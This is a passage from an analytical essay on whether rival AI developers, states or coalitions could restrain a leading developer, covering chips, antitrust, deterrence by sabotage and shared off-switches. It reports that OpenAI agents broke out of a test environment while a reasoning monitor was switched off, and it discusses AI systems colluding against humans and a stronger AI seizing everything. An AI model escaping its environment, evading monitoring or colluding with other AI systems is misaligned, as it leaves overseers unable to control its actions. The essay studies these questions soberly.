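But a lead of a few months can now make a great difference. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 and Astra two months later. Curi, Mills and Fried reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that Astra brought major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. A developer two months behind OpenAI would have had none of these gains.

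The same delay matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, and capability on some measure doubles every year. The leader is then always about 19% ahead. If AI takes over much of the research and capability doubles every month, the same three-month gap gives the leader eight times the follower's capability. The follower will speed up too when its own AI takes over that much of the research, but by then the leader may have done something irreversible.

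Nobody has a measure of capability that works this neatly, but the first step has happened. According to Curi and colleagues, OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern".

### Whether peers can see unreleased models

Peers can't restrain a developer over a model they don't know about. Five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that it had a stronger unreleased model, which had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A company that wanted to hide such a model could have kept the result secret.

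States can see more than rivals or customers can. Large data centers are visible from satellites, and chip orders leave records. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a single unknown software flaw in iPhones or in Slack, the office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But a satellite picture of a data center shows roughly how much computing power it has, not whether the chips are serving customers or training something new. A better training method leaves no trace visible from outside.

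Even the developer may misjudge its own model. According to 爱范儿, OpenAI admitted that before its agents broke out of a test environment, it already had a warning tool that monitored its models' reasoning, but had left it off because it underestimated the model. So peers only partly meet the forager condition of being able to see what an upstart is doing. They can usually tell that a developer is building something big, but they may not know what it can do.

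### What the leader needs from others

Chips are the strongest point of leverage. Only a few companies can make the chips that train the most capable models, and no AI developer can quickly replace them. But OpenAI plans to make its own chips and build its own data centers, which would make it less dependent on its suppliers. Electricity gives weaker leverage, because a rich company can pay for its own power plant.

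Staff were very powerful in 2023, when OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated by threatening to resign. That threat will be weaker if models can do much of their work. OpenAI has demonstrated an automated system that can do a week of a junior AI researcher's work, though the company still needs its best people to decide what to study.

Customers can easily leave an AI developer. Anthropic's coding tools won over many programmers and businesses that OpenAI had expected to keep. But customers leave for the better product, which hurts developers that fall behind and gives more money to the one with the most capable model. This differs from a Hadza man moving camp to get away from a bully. Customers would restrain a dangerous leader only if they cared more about the danger than about the product, or if they expected the leader to misuse its power over them.

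Of the conditions that helped foragers hold down would-be rulers, the best supported is that nobody controlled the main source of wealth. In AI that source is computing power. Abecassis and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the US had about 75% of it, China 15% and the EU 5%. Several companies share the American portion, so no developer has a monopoly, though the US as a country comes close to having one. Abecassis and colleagues also warn that training costs are enormous while serving one more customer costs little, which tends to leave a market with only a few successful companies.

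### Agreement and competition law

Rivalry is a bigger obstacle to an agreement among leading AI developers than their number, since there are fewer of them than adults in a typical forager band. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race toward ever more powerful models.

Competition law is another obstacle. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on limiting what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less. An agreement to hold back better models could look like such an agreement. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit claims this could harm their paying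 subscribers.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to put up a barrier against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

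Their suspicion is reasonable. Companies that agreed to release nothing new for a year could save billions on training and keep charging the same prices, whether or not the delay made anyone safer.

Others think existing antitrust law leaves enough room for cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) the harder question of whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Sharing a test for dangerous behavior is fairly easy to defend, but the joint delay that would restrain a leader is much harder to justify.

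So while foragers can criticize a big shot without anyone's permission, American developers can hardly form a coalition to slow the leader unless the authority above them allows it.

### Whether numbers would still count

Under the square law, even a very strong party can lose to a modest number of weak ones if they can all use their strength against it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models a case where they can't, because nobody can form a coalition. Stronger agents in the model can seize what weaker ones own without losing anything themselves. An AI that is stronger than each human ends up with everything if it always wants more. If it wants only a limited amount, the humans keep the rest.

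Hendrycks pointed out in 2023 that a coalition of AI systems can restrain a member only while that member is weaker than all the others combined. He added that an AI with few vulnerabilities may be hard to destroy, whereas an arrow can kill any human.

*Will there be an AI hegemon* discusses whether somebody could gain so much power through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, that no coalition of rivals could constrain them. A commenter thought that if the change came quickly, the developer would be more likely to hold such power than the government of the country where it is based. In that case, even the government could no longer control the developer.

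Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they govern have comparable minds. When one side is radically more capable, checks that used to back each other up begin to fail together. An auditor, a judge and a rival company may all need to understand what the leading developer has built, so if one of them can't, the others probably can't either.

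No AI developer is close to being too powerful for states to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have no armies, and governments can enter the buildings they use. But this may change quickly if AI speeds up weapons research, and peers who wait for proof that it has changed may act too late.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, think that states already have a way to stop one another. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state would be foolish to seek a monopoly on superintelligence, because it would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

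Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. A state spies on the developer's messages, staff and buildings.
2. It secretly spoils the training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks the data centers or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. It bombs them.
5. It threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or widens the conflict.

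The argument that peers could stop a leading developer depends on attack being easier than defense. Burying a data center would protect it from missiles, but building it would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The data center would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

This arrangement is close to what Woodburn reported about the Hadza, among whom a man with a bow can kill a bully without anyone's help. Each state acts for itself, so the arrangement doesn't need a coalition and largely avoids the free-rider problem. A drawback, as with Hadza killings, is that a state that misjudges its rival can act without asking anybody.

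One objection is that sabotage only delays a project, because the developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere and start again. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that repeated delays are enough, since the aim is to make a bid for monopoly pointless. They also don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

Detection is a bigger problem. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but there is no agreed definition of a "destabilizing" AI project, and the same data center can run chatbots one week and train a dangerous model the next. If the leader got ahead through a better method rather than more chips, its rivals might see nothing unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce this uncertainty, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. They admit that this idea is speculative, and states would have to trust the inspecting AI.

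#### The risk of war

Sabotage may also start a war. Suppose a state thinks an attack on a rival's data center has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 5% chance of leading to a war that would be as bad for it as letting the rival win. Attacking then makes sense if the project has more than a 10% chance of ending in disaster for the attacker, because halving a 10% risk removes 5 percentage points, which equals the risk of war.

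Two governments with the same facts could easily put the chance of disaster at 5% and 20%, and only the second would attack. The developer's government therefore couldn't be sure what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge and to build data centers far from cities. Both measures would help, but they wouldn't settle the governments' disagreement about how likely disaster is.

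Threatening sabotage probably works best against a huge project that takes years to build and worst against a sudden breakthrough. It also doesn't help companies, staff or customers, because sabotage would be a crime for them.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details to individual agreements but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

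The promise still seems to be formally in force. The charter was on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and a comparison by the campaign Not For Private Gain suggests that the whole charter, including this promise, survived the company's restructuring. But Altman (2026) leaves the promise out of *Our principles*. He writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could lead to a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up its own project.

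OpenAI can easily avoid keeping the promise, because it decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and how close that rival is to success. When Anthropic led in mid-2026, OpenAI reorganized itself to catch up. It may have judged that Anthropic didn't qualify, and it never had to explain why.

The promise also does the opposite of leveling, because the follower stops competing and joins the leader. Its defenders can reply that a leader with no close rivals has time to be careful, and that is a benefit if careless haste is the main danger. But the promise also leaves one project with more talent and fewer competitors, which makes that project harder to restrain if its owners want power for themselves. Anyone who fears both dangers has to decide which is worse in order to judge the promise.

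### Pooled development by middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries other than the US and China build advanced AI together. On their own, these countries must depend on American or Chinese models, which the supplier could withdraw, or do without them and fall behind.

Their figures put these countries far behind the US. In October 2025, the US had computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, and China had the equivalent of 231,000. The other members of the G7 had 79,000 between them, about 7% of the American total. The EU plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialized chips. Together they might have about half the computing power the US had in 2025, but the US is still adding more.

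Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. Most countries could not afford that alone, but a group of partner countries could. Talent is the partners' best asset, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. DeepSeek and Mistral have also come fairly close to the leaders while spending less.

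A pooled project would make the partners less dependent on the leader and better able to refuse its terms. It would also add another competitor to the race, one that might have to cut corners to catch up. Abecassis and colleagues see unmet demand for reliable AI and think the partners could specialize in it. That would help if customers valued reliability enough to give up some capability, but so far they have rewarded whoever has the most capable model.

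Forethought, a research group, doubts that middle powers can avoid dependence by default. One of its writers imagines the US producing 99% of the world's output after American companies build superintelligence. The writer advises middle powers to bargain now, because the US needs allies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to beat China. This advice is more realistic about chips, since some of those allies are essential to making them. But the allies have leverage only while the US needs them, and helping it win would end that need sooner.

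### Coalitions of states, closed and open

In June 2026 Amodei called for independent tests of powerful models and for governments to have the authority to block dangerous ones. He also proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would coordinate their rules, share chips and keep chips from adversaries. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes the proposals for testing and blocking models but objects to the coalition. An engineered disease or an AI out of control would harm members and non-members alike. Inspectors have to go where the dangers are, which may be outside the coalition, and states are unlikely to obey rules they did not help write.

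Ryan takes the nuclear age as a model, because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects rivals as well as friends. He wants the United Nations to start work on verification before the next big advance, with the states most exposed to the risks helping to set the standards. He acknowledges how hard this is. In 2001 the US abandoned negotiations on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of talks.

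A closed coalition is easier to form, but it will mostly restrain those outside it. If the leading developer is American, a club of democracies led by the US is likely to protect that developer's lead.

An open coalition could start with a few willing states and admit any other that accepted its inspections. Each new member would make the rules harder to escape. But the coalition's ability to stop a leader would depend more on which states joined than on how many. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could do more than a hundred states without chip factories, because they could hold up the supply of chips and the machines that make them. However, all four rely on the US for defense, so they would find it very hard to act against an American project.

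### Why members would stay out

All of these coalitions face the free-rider problem. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that pauses loses 10 but adds safety worth 4 to every developer, including itself. If all five pause, each gains 20 and loses 10, a net gain of 10. But a developer that keeps going while the other four pause gains 16 and loses nothing. Each therefore prefers to keep going, whatever the others do.

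A penalty of more than 6 for refusing to pause would make pausing the better choice. The Ju/'hoansi rarely need such penalties, because criticizing a neighbor is easy for them. A pause costs an AI developer billions, so a public statement isn't nearly enough. Its peers would need something valuable to withhold from anyone who refused, and chips are the best candidate.

Nobody can easily impose the penalty on the biggest states. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as Curi and colleagues reported. He may be wrong about China, but neither country can check what the other is doing, and that is enough to keep the US going.

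### When the coalition becomes the ruler

A coalition that can stop the leading developer can also stop anyone else. In Wrangham's account of human evolution, the men who killed the alpha took over his power and used it for their own ends. A coalition of AI companies could likewise use safety as a reason to keep out newcomers, as the American antitrust officials fear. Hendrycks saw a similar danger that the AI systems in his coalition might collude against humans.

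*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a general remedy of spreading power over AI among four kinds of actor in society, each able to constrain the others. That would help only if the actors stayed independent. For instance, a state that relies on a developer for its defense is a poor check on that developer.

It also matters what the coalition can do. A group that builds a superintelligence together holds the very power that people feared in a single leader. A group that can only halt projects is less dangerous, though it could still halt the wrong ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest joint off-switches, which several states would control together, and the voting rule makes a great difference to how well these would work. Suppose five states share a switch. Each has a 5% chance in a given year of wanting to stop a harmless project out of fear or self-interest, and a 20% chance of refusing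 to stop a dangerous one. If they decide independently, the results are:

| States needed to stop a project | Chance of stopping a harmless one | Chance of failing to stop a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 23% | 0.03% |
| Any three | 0.1% | 6% |
| All five | Almost zero | 67% |

Majority rule does well on both counts. The true figures would be worse, because real states that are allies tend to vote together rather than independently. If three of the five were close allies, they could approve their own projects and veto those of the other two, and so rule them.

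### When peers are enough

Peers can stop a leader only if they can notice the danger, agree on what to do, and wait for their action to take effect before the leader stops needing them or becomes able to defeat all of them combined. Suppose that noticing takes two months, agreeing takes three, and a cut in chip supplies takes four more to slow the leader down. The peers would then need nine months, so they could stop a leader that was a year away from that point but not one that was six months away.

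If the peers agreed in advance on what would trigger the cut, the nine months would shrink to six. Regular inspections might save another month or two. A leader with a large stock of chips could go on training long after deliveries stopped.

On present evidence, peers could stop a leading developer without a central authority if four conditions held. The leader would have to be only months ahead, with progress slow enough that a few months weren't decisive. It would have to keep depending on chips that others make. Its peers would have to be able to see what it was training. And those who control the chips would have to be willing to lose a major customer or anger the government that backs it. The first two conditions hold for now, the third holds only partly, and there is little sign of the fourth in any case where the leader was American.

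A central authority is necessary when holding back requires a large sacrifice and a competitor can gain by carrying on, because somebody has to make everyone stop at once. It is also necessary when a single mistake could be catastrophic, because inspectors must be able to enter a laboratory and halt the work before anything goes wrong. Peers can ask for that access, but a developer that is far ahead has little reason to grant it.

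The US government already has authority over American AI developers and could order them to slow down, or at least permit them to agree to do so. No such authority exists over both the US and China, and the two countries would probably need far longer than nine months to create one. Any restraint between them in the near future will therefore have to depend on inspections they both accept and threats they both believe.
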